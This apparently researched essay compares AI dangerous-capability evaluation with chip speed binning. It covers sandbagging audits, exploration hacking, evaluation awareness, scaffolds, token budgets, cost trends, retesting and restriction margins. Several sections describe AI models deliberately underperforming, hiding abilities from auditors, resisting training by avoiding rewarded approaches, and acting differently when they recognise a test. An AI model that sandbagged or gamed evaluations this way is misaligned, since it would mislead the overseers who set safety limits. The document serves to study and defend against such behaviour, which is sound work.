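Greenblatt and colleagues knew which models were hiding something. Taylor and colleagues, from the AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested whether people could work that out without being told. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on some tests. A second team had to say which models were sandbagging and on which tests. To confuse the second team, the first gave some of the models odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives.

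In the first phase, the investigators had 160 person-hours. They could read the models' answers, vary the prompts and examine internal activity, but they couldn't train the models. They classified one of the five models correctly. *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*, a summary of the study, reports that the investigators were more than 90% confident that each of the three honest models was sandbagging, and gave a 25% chance that a model that was sandbagging was doing so.

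One of the honest models was a copy of the investigators' weak comparison model, padded to look larger. They expected a larger model to be more capable, so they found its failures suspicious. They found nothing suspicious in the answers of one sandbagger, which had learned to imitate a weaker model closely. Measurements of its internal activity did point to deception, but the same method had raised false alarms over harmless habits in other models, and the investigators didn't trust it enough to act on it.

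In the second phase, the investigators had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. For each test, they trained the model repeatedly on one correct solution to a task. This exposed the sandbagger they had missed, but they still classified only two of the five models correctly. They ran out of time to apply the method to the only test where the other sandbagger was holding back. They also continued to suspect an honest model because its score on another test rose by 10 points.

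These results are less discouraging for setting a grade, because testers who want a ceiling don't need to know why a model's score was low, as long as they can raise it. In the researchers' full analysis, one example from the right test brought out the hidden performance of both sandbaggers every time. The honest model's extra 10 points count toward its ceiling too, since anyone who can train the model could get them.

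Training can also overstate how much ability a model was hiding. The second sandbagger was hiding 13 points on a hacking test, and training raised its score by about 35, a recovery of roughly 270%. In noughts and crosses, most of the models rose to nearly 100% because the opponent always played the same way, so the test measured memory, and a model could win by repeating the moves in the example. The errors from this method mostly make a model look more dangerous than it is, which is safer for a ceiling but would be bad for a floor.

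Testers can also catch a sandbagger by checking whether it scores worse than chance. Someone who guesses on four-choice questions will get about a quarter of them right. Someone who gets only 12 out of 100 right has probably recognized the correct answers and avoided them, since a guesser would do that badly only about one time in a thousand. Psychologists use this principle to detect patients who fake memory loss. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried it on small language models that had been told to underperform, and found that they favored certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. A model that always picks the second option will score about 25% if the correct answers are evenly spread, the same as an honest guesser.

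### When further training should work

Redwood Research argues that training should remove sandbagging if three conditions hold. A model that would underperform on the test tasks must also underperform on the training tasks, the training must penalize it for doing so, and the penalty must change its behavior. If any of these conditions doesn't hold, the training should fail to remove sandbagging. The third condition is plausible because "don't underperform" is a simple lesson, much like "don't refuse", which models learn from very few examples.

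The first step can fail when dangerous tasks are scarce. Suppose testers have ten, train the model on five chosen at random and test it on the others. If the model is sandbagging on only one task, there is a 50% chance that this task is left out of training, so the training never penalizes the sandbagging. Greenblatt and colleagues found that unlocking often spread from one subject to another, which would help the testers here. But when Taylor and colleagues trained a selective sandbagger on tasks where it wasn't underperforming, it kept underperforming on the others.

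The second step needs people who can recognize or demonstrate good work, which becomes difficult when a model knows more than they do or works differently. Redwood Research mentions a research benchmark on which AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did. An agent trained to copy the humans might do worse than one left to work its own way, and testers would then mistake the lower score for the best the agent can do.

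*Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026) tested whether a supervisor weaker than the model could train it to stop sandbagging. Examples from the weak supervisor disrupted the sandbagging, and reinforcement learning could then bring out the model's full performance in mathematics, science and programming. Without the examples, the model almost always learned to exploit flaws in the grading, and without reinforcement learning it stayed below its best when the supervisor was much weaker. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models* notes that the researchers had induced the sandbagging artificially and that the tasks were short, with no long projects in which a model could do subtle damage.

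*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests existing and new techniques for tasks that people can't supervise at all. No technique did well on all three of the realistic difficulties in the tests.

The third step can fail if the model interferes with its own training. In reinforcement learning, it could avoid trying the approaches that would earn a reward, so training never reinforces them. In *Exploration Hacking* (2026), Jang, Falck and colleagues built models that successfully resisted training this way, and found that leading models sometimes reasoned about doing so when they had enough information about their situation. Redwood Research thinks testers could often counter this by telling the model which approach to try and checking that it does.

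A developer could also argue that its model isn't sandbagging. According to Redwood Research, if a model hides an ability by underperforming on only a few tasks, those scores will stand out, and if it underperforms on many, ordinary training is more likely to remove the behavior. The argument is weakest for unusual skills, such as fooling a monitor, because nobody knows what score to expect. Redwood Research also relied on the models of the time being barely able to plan such a strategy, which developers can't assume about current ones.

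### Models that recognize a test

All of these methods assume that a model behaves much the same in testing as in use. The weak-supervision study found that its method fails when this assumption doesn't hold. According to a summary by MATS, an AI safety research program, a model that can tell training from deployment can perform well in training and go back to sandbagging once deployed.

Taylor and colleagues cite earlier work in which leading models showed awareness of being evaluated and behaved differently because of it. They also warn that future models may not need to reason in writing to decide when to sandbag. Testers would then lose a useful check, since a model's written reasoning is one place where they look for signs that it is holding back.

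A model that recognizes a test won't necessarily underperform. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used prompts to make models more aware of being tested, and the models then underperformed more, except in programming. There, models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they would do badly but still produced correct code. The paper suggests that this intention is harder to carry out when the code has to run. It recommends testing models in a range of settings instead of one fixed setup.

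A chip has no such response, because its transistors react to heat and voltage in the same way whoever supplies them. A factory tester's steadier power can make a chip seem better than it is, but Yi and Marquis could correct for that. Greenblatt and colleagues give a closer comparison in Volkswagen, which hid its cars' high emissions from inspectors. An inspector who corrected the test result for road conditions would still have underestimated the cars' emissions.

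A model's ability to recognize tests affects its measured floor as well as its ceiling. If it works more carefully when a task looks like a test, it will score higher in testing than in actual use, and the floor reported to the buyer will be too high.

### Whether any test can set an upper limit

Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations can prove what a model can do but can't establish an upper limit on its abilities, because there is no principled way to tell when testers have elicited a model's best performance. Further training doesn't solve this for abilities that humans can't demonstrate, such as finding a kind of software flaw that nobody has discovered, because testers would have no examples to train the model on.

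Experiments with password-locked models have this problem too. Redwood Research points out that they can only show whether a method recovers performance up to a level researchers have already seen. If a model has an ability that no known method brings out, nobody can design such an experiment to test for it.

Barnett and Thiergart make an exception for misuse, where testers only need to do better than the attackers, as with Redwood Research's bounding adversary. They consider this possible in principle, but in 2024 they thought it extremely likely that the tests then in use missed important threats or failed to bring out models' full abilities. They also doubt that testers could match a government's experts, whose skills are secret. They make no such exception for a model that acts on its own against its developers' wishes, because the model may be better at using its abilities than testers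 are at finding them.

Their argument rules out certainty, but a failed search can still be good evidence. Suppose testers think there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden dangerous ability, and their method finds such abilities 90% of the time. If it finds nothing, the chance that the ability is there falls to:

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.1}{0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.8} \approx 2.4\%$$

The 90% figure is the weak point, because testers can only estimate it from models whose hidden abilities they already know about, and a model that hides its abilities for its own reasons may be harder to unlock. If the method finds only 30% of real cases, then after a search finds nothing, there is still about a 15% chance that the model is hiding abilities. Barnett and Thiergart are right that no one currently knows whether 90% or 30% is closer for a capable model that recognizes tests.

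### Tests that are too easy

Even when a model cooperates fully, a test can be too easy to measure the limit of its ability. If the model solves every problem, which is called saturation, testers learn that its ability is at least as high as the test requires, but not how much higher.

Zeng ran into the same limit with a clock. Each path test was supposed to run faster and faster until it failed, but many still passed at the highest frequency the chip's clock generator could produce, so Zeng collected data on only 762 of the 1,109 tests. The missing results hardly mattered for speed binning, because those paths were fast and the slowest path sets a chip's rating. But testers looking for an AI model's ceiling most need the results that fall beyond the range they can measure.

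METR's confidence interval for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was so wide partly because its tasks were nearly saturated. The model could already do all but a few of them, so METR had little evidence of where its ability ended. Anthropic had the same difficulty when deciding whether the model could replace a junior researcher. Earlier models had failed its tests, but Opus 4.6 saturated them, so the company resorted to asking 16 of its researchers, who said no.

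Testers can write harder tasks, as METR has done, but these are expensive to calibrate. Timing two skilled people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of expert work, and models might be able to do the tasks reliably before the timing was finished.

High scores can also exaggerate what a model can do. Kapoor and colleagues note that developers increasingly train models on tasks that look like benchmarks, sometimes on the same software platforms. A model may therefore saturate a test without being equally good at messier work. Testers need a harder test when this happens, but saturation doesn't show that the model is dangerous.

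### What a single run leaves out

Most benchmarks report one model's score from one run. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 21 models on 16 benchmarks, ten times each, to estimate how much better users could do by choosing the best model for each question and trying more than once.

They first imagined a perfect selector that gives each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly. This would cut the error rate by 54% on average, compared with the best single model on each benchmark. If a perfect judge could also see the answers and pick a correct one whenever there was one, the reduction would be 66% with one attempt per model and 82% with ten.

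The paper's subtitle says that benchmarks miss 82% of model performance, but the 82% is an average of percentage reductions in errors, which gives easy benchmarks a lot of weight. On one set of Python problems, the selector raises accuracy from 97.4% to 99.5%, which cuts errors by 80%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, it raises accuracy from 40.8% to 49.0%, which cuts errors by only 14%. Average accuracy across all the benchmarks rises from 82.4% to 88.8%.

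These figures combine the strengths of 21 models, so they aren't the upper limit for any one of them. They also assume a judge that makes no mistakes and takes no time or money to use. That assumption is fairly realistic in some kinds of hacking, where an attacker can see whether an attempt worked, but quite unrealistic in biology, where checking an answer may take weeks in a laboratory. Still, the figures support the Frontier Model Forum's warning that attackers might combine models. A grade based on one run of one model doesn't cover such combinations, which attackers can easily make.

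Fowler and colleagues also correct for luck, because a selector that picks whichever model scored highest in a few attempts will often pick one that was just lucky. Without the correction, the estimated accuracy would have been 1.2% too high on average.

### What deeper access gives testers

Outside testers often can't use the methods that work best, because developers don't let them train the model or see inside it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels of access to a model:

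| Access | What testers can do | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send prompts and read the answers, sometimes with the reasoning or with refusals removed | Abilities that prompts and tools bring out, and some signs of refusal or underperformance |
| Grey-box | See some internal data, such as the probability of each answer, and train the model on their own examples | Abilities that appear only after training, and more precise scores |
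| White-box | See and change all the internal activity, and design their own training methods | Hidden behavior that leaves no trace in the answers |

Probabilities show what a small number of attempts would miss. If a model has a 2% chance of giving a correct answer, 20 attempts will produce no correct answer about two times in three, but a tester who can read the probability sees the 2% directly.

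The experiment by Taylor and colleagues suggests that moving from black-box to grey-box access matters most for finding a ceiling. The investigators had some access to the models' internal activity from the start and still misjudged four out of five models. They reliably brought out the hidden performance only by training on examples from the test itself.

Testers with deeper access could leak the developer's technical secrets or misuse a version of the model without safeguards, and supervising them takes up employees' time. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these problems with measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and work on the developer's premises. They suggest black-box access for minor updates and white-box access when a model is much more capable than the last one or when the decision to release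 it depends on the results.

Testers also need time. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is considered appropriate for most evaluations. Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. In the first phase of the sandbagging experiment, the investigators had 160 hours, equivalent to four people working for a week, and classified one model correctly.

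## Whether a grade stays true after testing

A test measures a system on one day, but people rely on the grade for years. Chips wear out in that time, whereas an AI model's weights don't, and an exact copy will work in ten years as it does today. But people can do more with the model over time as they build better scaffolds, buy more computation for the same money and train it further.

Both kinds of change make the original grade less safe. Wear slows a chip, so its floor can drop below the speed on the label. New methods raise a model's ceiling. If $S_t$ is the set of conditions open to an attacker at time $t$, and published methods stay public, then for unchanged weights:

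$$\text{ceiling}(S_{t+1}) \geq \text{ceiling}(S_t)$$

### Processors that needed more voltage as they aged

The invented chip sold at 2.8 GHz has 23 picoseconds of slack in bad conditions, so its critical path could slow by almost 7% before the chip made errors. At 2.9 GHz, its only slack would be the guardband, and a slowdown of about 3% would be enough to cause errors. Raising the voltage can make up for lost speed, so aging can appear as a rise in the chip's minimum working voltage, the lowest at which it runs correctly at a given speed.

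This happened to Intel's 13th and 14th generation Core desktop processors, which began crashing in customers' machines. In 2024 Intel reported that the minimum voltage the affected chips needed to run had risen significantly across multiple cores, and that the effects of high voltage accumulated over time. Hannaford's *Intel Core 13th and 14th Gen Desktop Instability Root Cause Update* gave Intel's diagnosis that high voltage and heat had aged a vulnerable circuit in the network that carries the clock signal around each core, which changed the share of each tick for which the signal was on.

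Intel found four ways in which a machine could cause this damage:

| Cause | Intel's remedy |
|---|---|
| Motherboards exceeded Intel's power guidance | Recommended default settings |
| Code let the i9 models run at high performance levels while hot | Update 0x125, June 2024 |
| Code requested high voltages too often and for too long | Update 0x129, August 2024 |
| Code requested high voltages, especially when the processor was idle or lightly loaded | Update 0x12B, September 2024 |

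The updates changed the processor's microcode, the low-level program that controls how it operates. One limited voltage requests above 1.55 volts. Intel later issued another update, 0x12F, after reports about machines that had run light workloads for several days without a break.

An ordinary speed test on a new chip can't reveal damage that builds up over months. Engineers looking for harsh conditions might also have started with heavy workloads, but some of this damage happened while the processor was under light load.

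The patch could prevent further wear, but Tom's Hardware's *Intel releases extended warranty details for 13th and 14th-gen chips* noted that it would not repair processors that were already unstable. Intel declined to recall the chips and instead extended the warranty by two years, to five for boxed processors, according to HotHardware's *Intel Extends Warranty For 13th/14th Gen CPUs As Stability Issues Linger*.

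### Defects that pass the speed test

Some chips leave the factory with a flaw that will get worse. One example is a resistive open, a damaged connection that still conducts but has too much resistance. It delays signals slightly, but an otherwise fast chip can still meet its rating. In use, the damage can grow much faster than ordinary wear.

A single speed measurement can't separate such a chip from one that is healthy and a little slow. Measurements at several voltages might, because the two kinds of delay respond to voltage differently. Najafi-Haghi, Klemme and colleagues (2022), in *On Extracting Reliability Information from Speed Binning*, start from a textbook approximation for the delay of a transistor, where $V$ is the supply voltage, $V_t$ is the threshold voltage, and $K$ and $\alpha$ are constants:

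$$\tau(V) = K\,\frac{V}{(V - V_t)^{\alpha}}$$

A slightly higher threshold adds a little delay at high voltage and a lot at low voltage, where $V$ is close to $V_t$. Extra resistance adds about the same delay at every voltage. The difference is easy to see in three invented gates:

| Gate | Delay at 0.9 V | Delay at 0.5 V |
|---|---|---|
| Fast and healthy | 20 ps | 46 ps |
| Slow and healthy | 22 ps | 67 ps |
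| Fast with a resistive open | 22 ps | 49 ps |

The last two gates look the same at 0.9 volts, and all three could pass. At 0.5 volts, the defective gate is much faster than expected for a healthy gate with the same delay at 0.9 volts.

Najafi-Haghi and colleagues simulated three multiplier circuits, with 10,000 healthy and 10,000 defective copies of each, and calculated their top speeds at up to 13 voltages. They then trained a classifier to recognize the defective ones. Its precision was roughly 0.8, so if a maker discarded the chips it flagged, about one in five of them would be good. Makers that already measure speed at several voltages would need no extra tests.

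In the simulation, 80% of the discarded chips were actually faulty. That share would probably be much lower in a factory, because half the simulated chips were defective. If only 1% of chips were defective and the error rates stayed the same, about 4% of the discarded chips would be faulty. The method could still help a manufacturer choose which chips to examine more closely.

### More performance from the same weights

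Scaffolds that people build after a model's release can improve performance more than the next model does. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) compared results on SWE-bench, a set of software engineering tasks, for models released up to October 2025. It set the strongest model of each period, run with a minimal scaffold, against the best agent that outside developers had built by then. The gap was widest in late 2024, when the better scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. New models with the minimal scaffold didn't match the best agent from the previous generation.

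The gap had narrowed in the latest results, but AISI couldn't tell whether this was because scaffolds had become less important, the benchmark had become too easy, or developers hadn't yet built good scaffolds for the newest models.

Computation can have an even larger effect. Testers usually limit how many tokens (short pieces of text) a model may use on a task, to keep costs down and results comparable. AISI and the security company Irregular raised those limits in March 2026. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes how they ran models released by the end of November 2025 on private hacking tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 steps at Irregular. A tool that condensed earlier work helped the models keep track of such long attempts.

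About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If $B$ is the budget, $B_0$ a smaller one that testers have already tried, and $g$ the gain per doubling, then:

$$s(B) \approx s(B_0) + g \log_2 \frac{B}{B_0}$$

AISI describes an illustrative model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The token count doubles about 4.6 times between those points, so $g$ would be about 5.4 points per doubling. The average attempt at AISI's highest limit cost around $10. The samples were large enough to show the trend but too small for precise success rates.

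Like METR, AISI estimates 80% time horizons, but for hacking tasks. With a fixed budget of 2.5 million tokens, the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024 as new models came out. AISI's follow-up study, *More compute, more capability*, reports that raising the budget to 50 million tokens increased the leading models' horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. This sevenfold increase is 2.8 doublings, about as much as 13 months of new releases added at the smaller budget.

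The 14-hour figure is rough. It probably extends beyond the tasks the models attempted, since the longest task in an earlier AISI analysis took a person 12 hours. But the effect also appears in individual results. With fewer than 30 million tokens, no model could complete a simulated network attack that takes an expert around 20 hours.

Newer models gained more from large computing budgets than older ones. A low limit therefore underestimates newer models more and makes progress look slower than it is. But on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks the gains are largest where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, but METR's results suggest the gains may not extend to all software engineering tasks.

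A large budget can be spent on one long attempt or many shorter ones in parallel. Parallel attempts show part of what happens when someone runs many copies of a model, but they don't measure how much agents gain by dividing up a job.

### Improvements that cost an attacker $36

OpenAI tested gpt-oss against an attacker with millions of dollars for computing. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested what someone could do with far less. They took a freely available model with 32 billion parameters and tried to improve its hacking without help from an expert or a stronger model. The model originally solved 58% of 36 test challenges, taken from a competition for high-school students, when given one attempt at each. They raised this to over 80% with eight hours of computing on one high-end AI chip, at a total cost of less than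 $36.

Some of that gain came from letting the model try several times, which a live system may prevent by locking an account after a few failures. Wei and colleagues found larger gains where the agent could start over. Letting the model revise its own instructions after a failure worked better than just repeating the attempt.

The researchers also changed the model's weights by training it on 33 of its own successful attempts. It then did better on challenges it hadn't trained on. Training for twice as long made its attempts less varied, so repeated tries helped less.

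The study used easy challenges and an old model, so its percentages don't carry over to current systems. It is more useful as evidence about cost. People can improve a model for the price of a meal, and a grade based on the assumption that only rich attackers will modify it doesn't account for them.

### How far further training can go

A tester who could predict the effect of future training could include it in the original grade. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such predictions hold, using scores for about 7,000 open models from 2022 to 2026 on six benchmarks. The models had gone through many kinds of post-training, the training that follows a model's initial and usually most expensive stage.

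For each benchmark, the researchers estimated a boundary that 98% of models should fall below, given the computation used in their initial training. They fitted the boundary to models from one period and checked it on models from the next, using four periods up to March 2025. On four benchmarks of knowledge, science and general reasoning, the share of newer models below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of 98%. On difficult mathematics problems, too many newer models exceeded it. Instruction-following results also changed somewhat.

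The researchers then evaluated 2,400 models that weren't in the original data, some released as late as March 2026. The boundary still held on most benchmarks, with mathematics again the main exception. Most of the improvement in mathematics came from models with a lot of initial training, and smaller models showed little sign of improving in general.

This is encouraging for testers who want a grade to cover later training, at least in some subjects. But if only 96% of models fall below a boundary meant to cover 98%, twice as many exceed it as expected. The measure also ignores how far models exceed the boundary, and one very capable model could be enough for an attacker.

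The study compares different models and doesn't follow one set of weights over time. It also leaves out new scaffolds and larger token budgets, which can raise a model's maximum performance without any training. A tester could use the study's boundary to estimate gains from ordinary post-training but would still need other evidence about how people will use the model.

Developers also update models, and a grade for one version doesn't automatically apply to the next, even under the same product name. A higher average score can hide worse results on some tasks. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite. A company whose work resembles those tasks could see worst-case performance fall after an upgrade.

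### How quickly an attacker's budget goes further

Some grades depend on what an attacker can afford, so they can stop being true as AI gets cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026, for Epoch AI) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. A version of OpenAI's o3, released in January 2025, could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

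Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at 5- to 10-fold a year, and so does Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, which gives the example of a task that an AI system can at first complete only for $50,000. Suppose that task is an attack, and a grade covers attackers who can spend $1,000. If the price falls by a factor of $r$ each year, the attack comes within their budget after this many years:

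$$t = \frac{\ln(50{,}000 / 1{,}000)}{\ln r}$$

| Yearly fall in price | Time until the attack costs $1,000 |
|---|---|
| 5-fold | 29 months |
| 10-fold | 20 months |
| 13-fold | 18 months |

The wait could be shorter for a new capability. Roodman and Bye found that prices fall 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the rate slows steadily between those figures, the attack's price would fall to $1,000 in about 13 months. They warn against reading their numbers as exact, because benchmark scores measure useful work imperfectly.

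Most of this fall may come from people switching to new models. GPT-5.6 Luna's low price doesn't make o3 more dangerous, so it is no reason to move o3 to another tier. But with Luna at that price, it is no longer safe to assume that an attacker with $1,000 can't get o3's level of performance.

An attacker who keeps using the same model gains more slowly. Roodman and Bye calculate that the price of computing falls about a sixth as fast as the price of a given score, which works out to roughly 1.5-fold a year. At AISI's illustrative rate of 5.4 points per doubling, cheaper computing would raise that attacker's success rate by about 3 points a year. Better software for running models could add to this gain.

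### Testing again

The best argument for repeated testing is that even experts have misjudged how fast abilities improve. In November 2025, AISI estimated that time horizons for hacking were doubling every eight months. A few months later, it roughly halved that estimate, and then Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 significantly outperformed the new trend. A developer that used the first estimate to set a long-lasting grade would have allowed for too little progress. Retesting replaces part of that forecast with a measurement.

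Repeating a test also costs less than designing it. At $10 an attempt, running 78 hacking tasks ten times each would cost about $7,800 in tokens. Skilled people would still have to find and try the latest scaffolds, which could cost much more. For groups that monitor many retrained versions of open models, Zhang and colleagues developed a way to choose which ones to evaluate. It gave nearly the same boundaries with about 20% of the usual computation.

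Redwood Research suggests treating a changing situation as a series of periods in which conditions stay roughly the same. Before each period, testers try to get the most out of the model under assumptions somewhat worse than current conditions. The grade then has to last only until the next test, so it needs a smaller allowance for later gains than a grade meant to last for years.

A fixed schedule still leaves gaps. If testers repeat their work every six months and a powerful new scaffold appears at a random time, attackers will have it for three months on average before the next test. Developers can shorten that delay by testing again after any change to the weights, before offering new tools or larger token budgets, and when someone publishes a scaffold that clearly improves similar models. They should also retest if a user reportedly gets the model to do something it failed to do in testing.

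Some triggers can be numerical. About two of every 100 new models should exceed a 98% boundary like the one Zhang and colleagues use. Six or more would exceed it by chance less than 2% of the time, so a count that high would suggest that training methods had improved. Testers could also track the cost per success, which Irregular proposed as a measure of whether an attack is affordable. If 100 attempts cost $1,000 and four succeed, each success costs $250. If a grade is based on attackers being able to spend only $200, testers would need to review it as the cost per success approached $200.

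Testers can sometimes tell in advance that a grade won't last. AISI recommends reporting how a model's score rises with its token budget, because a score that was still rising when the test stopped is only a lower limit on the model's ability. Several measurements can reveal a problem that a single measurement would not, as in the Stuttgart method for finding chip defects.

When a new test gives a worse result, a developer that runs the model on its own servers may only need to remove a tool or limit the tokens per task, rather than withdraw the model or restrict access to it. A token limit resembles Intel's limit on voltage requests, since both keep the system away from conditions that have become unsafe. Attackers may get around a token limit by spreading their work over many accounts, so the developer also has to watch for coordinated use.

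Frequent testing makes planning harder for buyers, because developers may withdraw a model after a new result. A company that has built its refund system around that model needs time to replace it, and an unexpected withdrawal could be as disruptive as a technical failure. Developers can reduce this problem by publishing what would trigger a withdrawal and by restricting only the dangerous uses. Repeating a weak test doesn't make a grade more reliable. A model that hid an ability the first time may hide it again, and test tasks that leak into training data will make a later model look better than it is.

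### Checking for errors while the system runs

Chips can also respond to changes between tests. Najafi-Haghi and colleagues describe chips that adjust their voltage and frequency during use to save energy and reduce aging. This is safe only if the maker knows the chip's top speed at each voltage it will use.

A more direct method is to detect signals that arrive late. In 2003, researchers at the University of Michigan published a design called Razor, in which certain registers store each value twice, once at the clock tick and again a fraction of a clock cycle later. If the two values differ, the signal arrived late. The chip then uses the second value and takes a little extra time to repair the computation. A controller lowers the voltage when errors are rare and raises it when they become common.

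Suppose the invented chip runs at 2.8 GHz, with ticks 357 picoseconds apart, and aging has lengthened its critical path to 370 picoseconds. An ordinary chip would now store wrong values. With a second check 50 picoseconds after the tick, the chip would catch the late signal and correct the error. It would miss a signal that took longer than 407 picoseconds, so designers have to keep delays below that limit.

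Razor lets a chip run safely with a much smaller guardband because the right value arrives almost immediately and the chip can undo the mistake. Some AI work allows similar checks. For example, an agent can run the code it has written and fix whatever fails, which improves the worst result a buyer gets. But a refund or a medical answer may have no second value to compare it with.

Monitoring helps even less with a ceiling. A developer can scan conversations for signs of a cyberattack and suspend an account, but by then the attacker may already have the information. Monitoring can limit how often people misuse a model and show developers that a grade is out of date, but it gives little reason to accept a smaller margin for the most serious dangers.

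### Released weights

None of these restrictions works on weights that people have already downloaded, as OpenAI acknowledged for gpt-oss. Intel had a similar problem with its microcode updates, which reached customers through motherboard and computer makers and protected only the machines on which someone installed them. Intel's problem was milder because its customers wanted the fix, while someone misusing a model has good reason to keep the old version.

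Dangerous abilities may also become available this way after only a short wait. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reported that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models. People can run such models at home, where no developer can count their tokens or read their conversations.

It is still worth retesting a model after its weights are released. If retesting shows that a new scaffold makes an open model much better at finding software flaws, software companies can look for those flaws before attackers do, and developers can take the result into account before releasing another model.

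## How tiers should be drawn and how wide the margin should be

Some grades will be wrong however well testers search and however often they retest. A wider safety margin reduces chip failures and dangerous releases, but it also means that more fast chips are sold cheaply and more safe models are restricted unnecessarily.

### What a narrower guardband is worth

Zeng counted the fast chips graded slow and the slow chips graded fast among the 411 chips in the wafer experiment, treating each chip's speed in the functional tests as its true speed. The boundary between the two grades was the average speed in those tests, which made 232 chips fast and 179 slow. Zeng then graded the chips twice with each structural test, first using that boundary and then using the test's own average. The arrows lead from the first result to the second.

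| Structural test | Fast chips graded slow | Slow chips graded fast | Guardband needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching tests that include the memories | 7.5% → 4.4% | 5.4% → 6.6% | 1.8% → 2.2% |
| Switching tests that avoid the memories | 18.7% → 3.2% | 0.8% → 6.1% | 1.1% → 2.2% |
| Memory self-test | 34.8% → 3.9% | 0.5% → 5.4% | 1.8% → 2.2% |
| Predicted slow paths from register to register | 0% → 5.8% | 35.3% → 7.3% | 10.3% → 6.4% |
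| Predicted slow paths through memories or across clock ticks | 55.6% → 1.9% | 0% → 4.8% | 0% → 2.2% |

The error columns give shares of all the chips, and Zeng had data on only 207 chips for the last row. The guardband is the margin that would have let every slow chip in the fast grade still work at its labelled speed.

With the first boundary, the register-to-register tests put about 145 of the 179 slow chips in the fast grade. Giving each test its own boundary corrected for tests that ran too fast or too slow, and total errors fell in every row. But in four of the five rows it also put more slow chips in the fast grade, which a maker looking only at overall accuracy would miss. The memory self-test misgraded 35% of chips with the first boundary and 9% with its own, but the share of slow chips it graded as fast rose from 0.5% to 5.4%.

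The guardband depends on the size of the worst error, not the number of errors. With the first boundary, the memory self-test promoted about two slow chips and the switching tests that include the memories promoted about 22, but both needed a guardband of 1.8%.

Zeng also estimates that a maker selling a million chips could earn $4 million more by cutting its guardband from 3% to 2%, because about 8% of the chips would move up a grade and sell for $50 more each. If each chip that failed in use cost the maker $500 (an invented figure), the cut would be profitable as long as fewer than 8,000 of the 80,000 promoted chips failed.

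### The chance of danger at which to restrict a model

A chip maker subtracts the guardband before promising a speed, whereas a tester adds the margin before clearing a model. If $m$ is the measured result, $g$ the margin, $r$ the promised speed and $d$ the score at which a model becomes dangerous, the two rules are:

$$\text{promise } r \text{ only if } m - g \geq r \qquad\qquad \text{clear the model only if } m + g < d$$

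Suppose a model scores 56% on a test of a dangerous skill, the danger level is 60%, and the margin is 5 points. Adding the margin gives 61%, so the tester doesn't clear the model. A tester who copied the chip maker's rule would subtract the margin, get 51%, and clear it.

The right margin follows from the costs of the two errors. Let $p$ be the chance that the model is dangerous, $C_m$ the cost of missing a danger and $C_r$ the cost of a needless restriction. Clearing the model has an expected cost of $p\,C_m$, and restricting it has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_r$. Restricting is therefore cheaper when:

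$$p > \frac{C_r}{C_r + C_m}$$

If a missed danger does 99 times as much harm as a needless restriction, the tester should restrict a model whenever its chance of being dangerous is above 1%. Most restrictions under this rule will turn out to be needless. Suppose 100 models each have a 2% chance of being dangerous, and count each needless restriction as one unit of harm. Restricting all of them does 98 units of harm on average, while clearing all of them lets through two dangerous models on average and does 198. Restricting them all is therefore the better policy, even though a developer would be correct to complain that 98 of the restrictions were unnecessary.

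The formula also works for chips. If the maker gains $50 from a promotion and loses $500 from a failure, it should promote a chip when the chance of failure is below about 9%. A chip maker can therefore tolerate a much higher chance of error than someone clearing a model that might help with a biological attack.

To turn a chance into a margin, testers need to know how far their measurements tend to be off. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points:

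| Cost of a missed danger, in needless restrictions | Restrict when the chance of danger exceeds | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 3.8 points |
| 99 | 1% | 7.0 points |
| 999 | 0.1% | 9.3 points |

Counting a missed danger as ten times as bad adds only two or three points to the margin, but doubling the standard deviation doubles the margin. People who disagree about how bad a missed danger is may therefore end up with similar margins, while a more precise test makes the margin much narrower.

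That result depends on the bell curve. A better scaffold once raised GPT-4 Turbo's success on a set of software flaws from 5% to 71%, far more than a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points would allow for. If there is a 2% chance that the testers have missed a method like that, a 7-point margin doesn't bring the chance of danger below 1%, and they have to bring in a stronger test team or restrict the model anyway.

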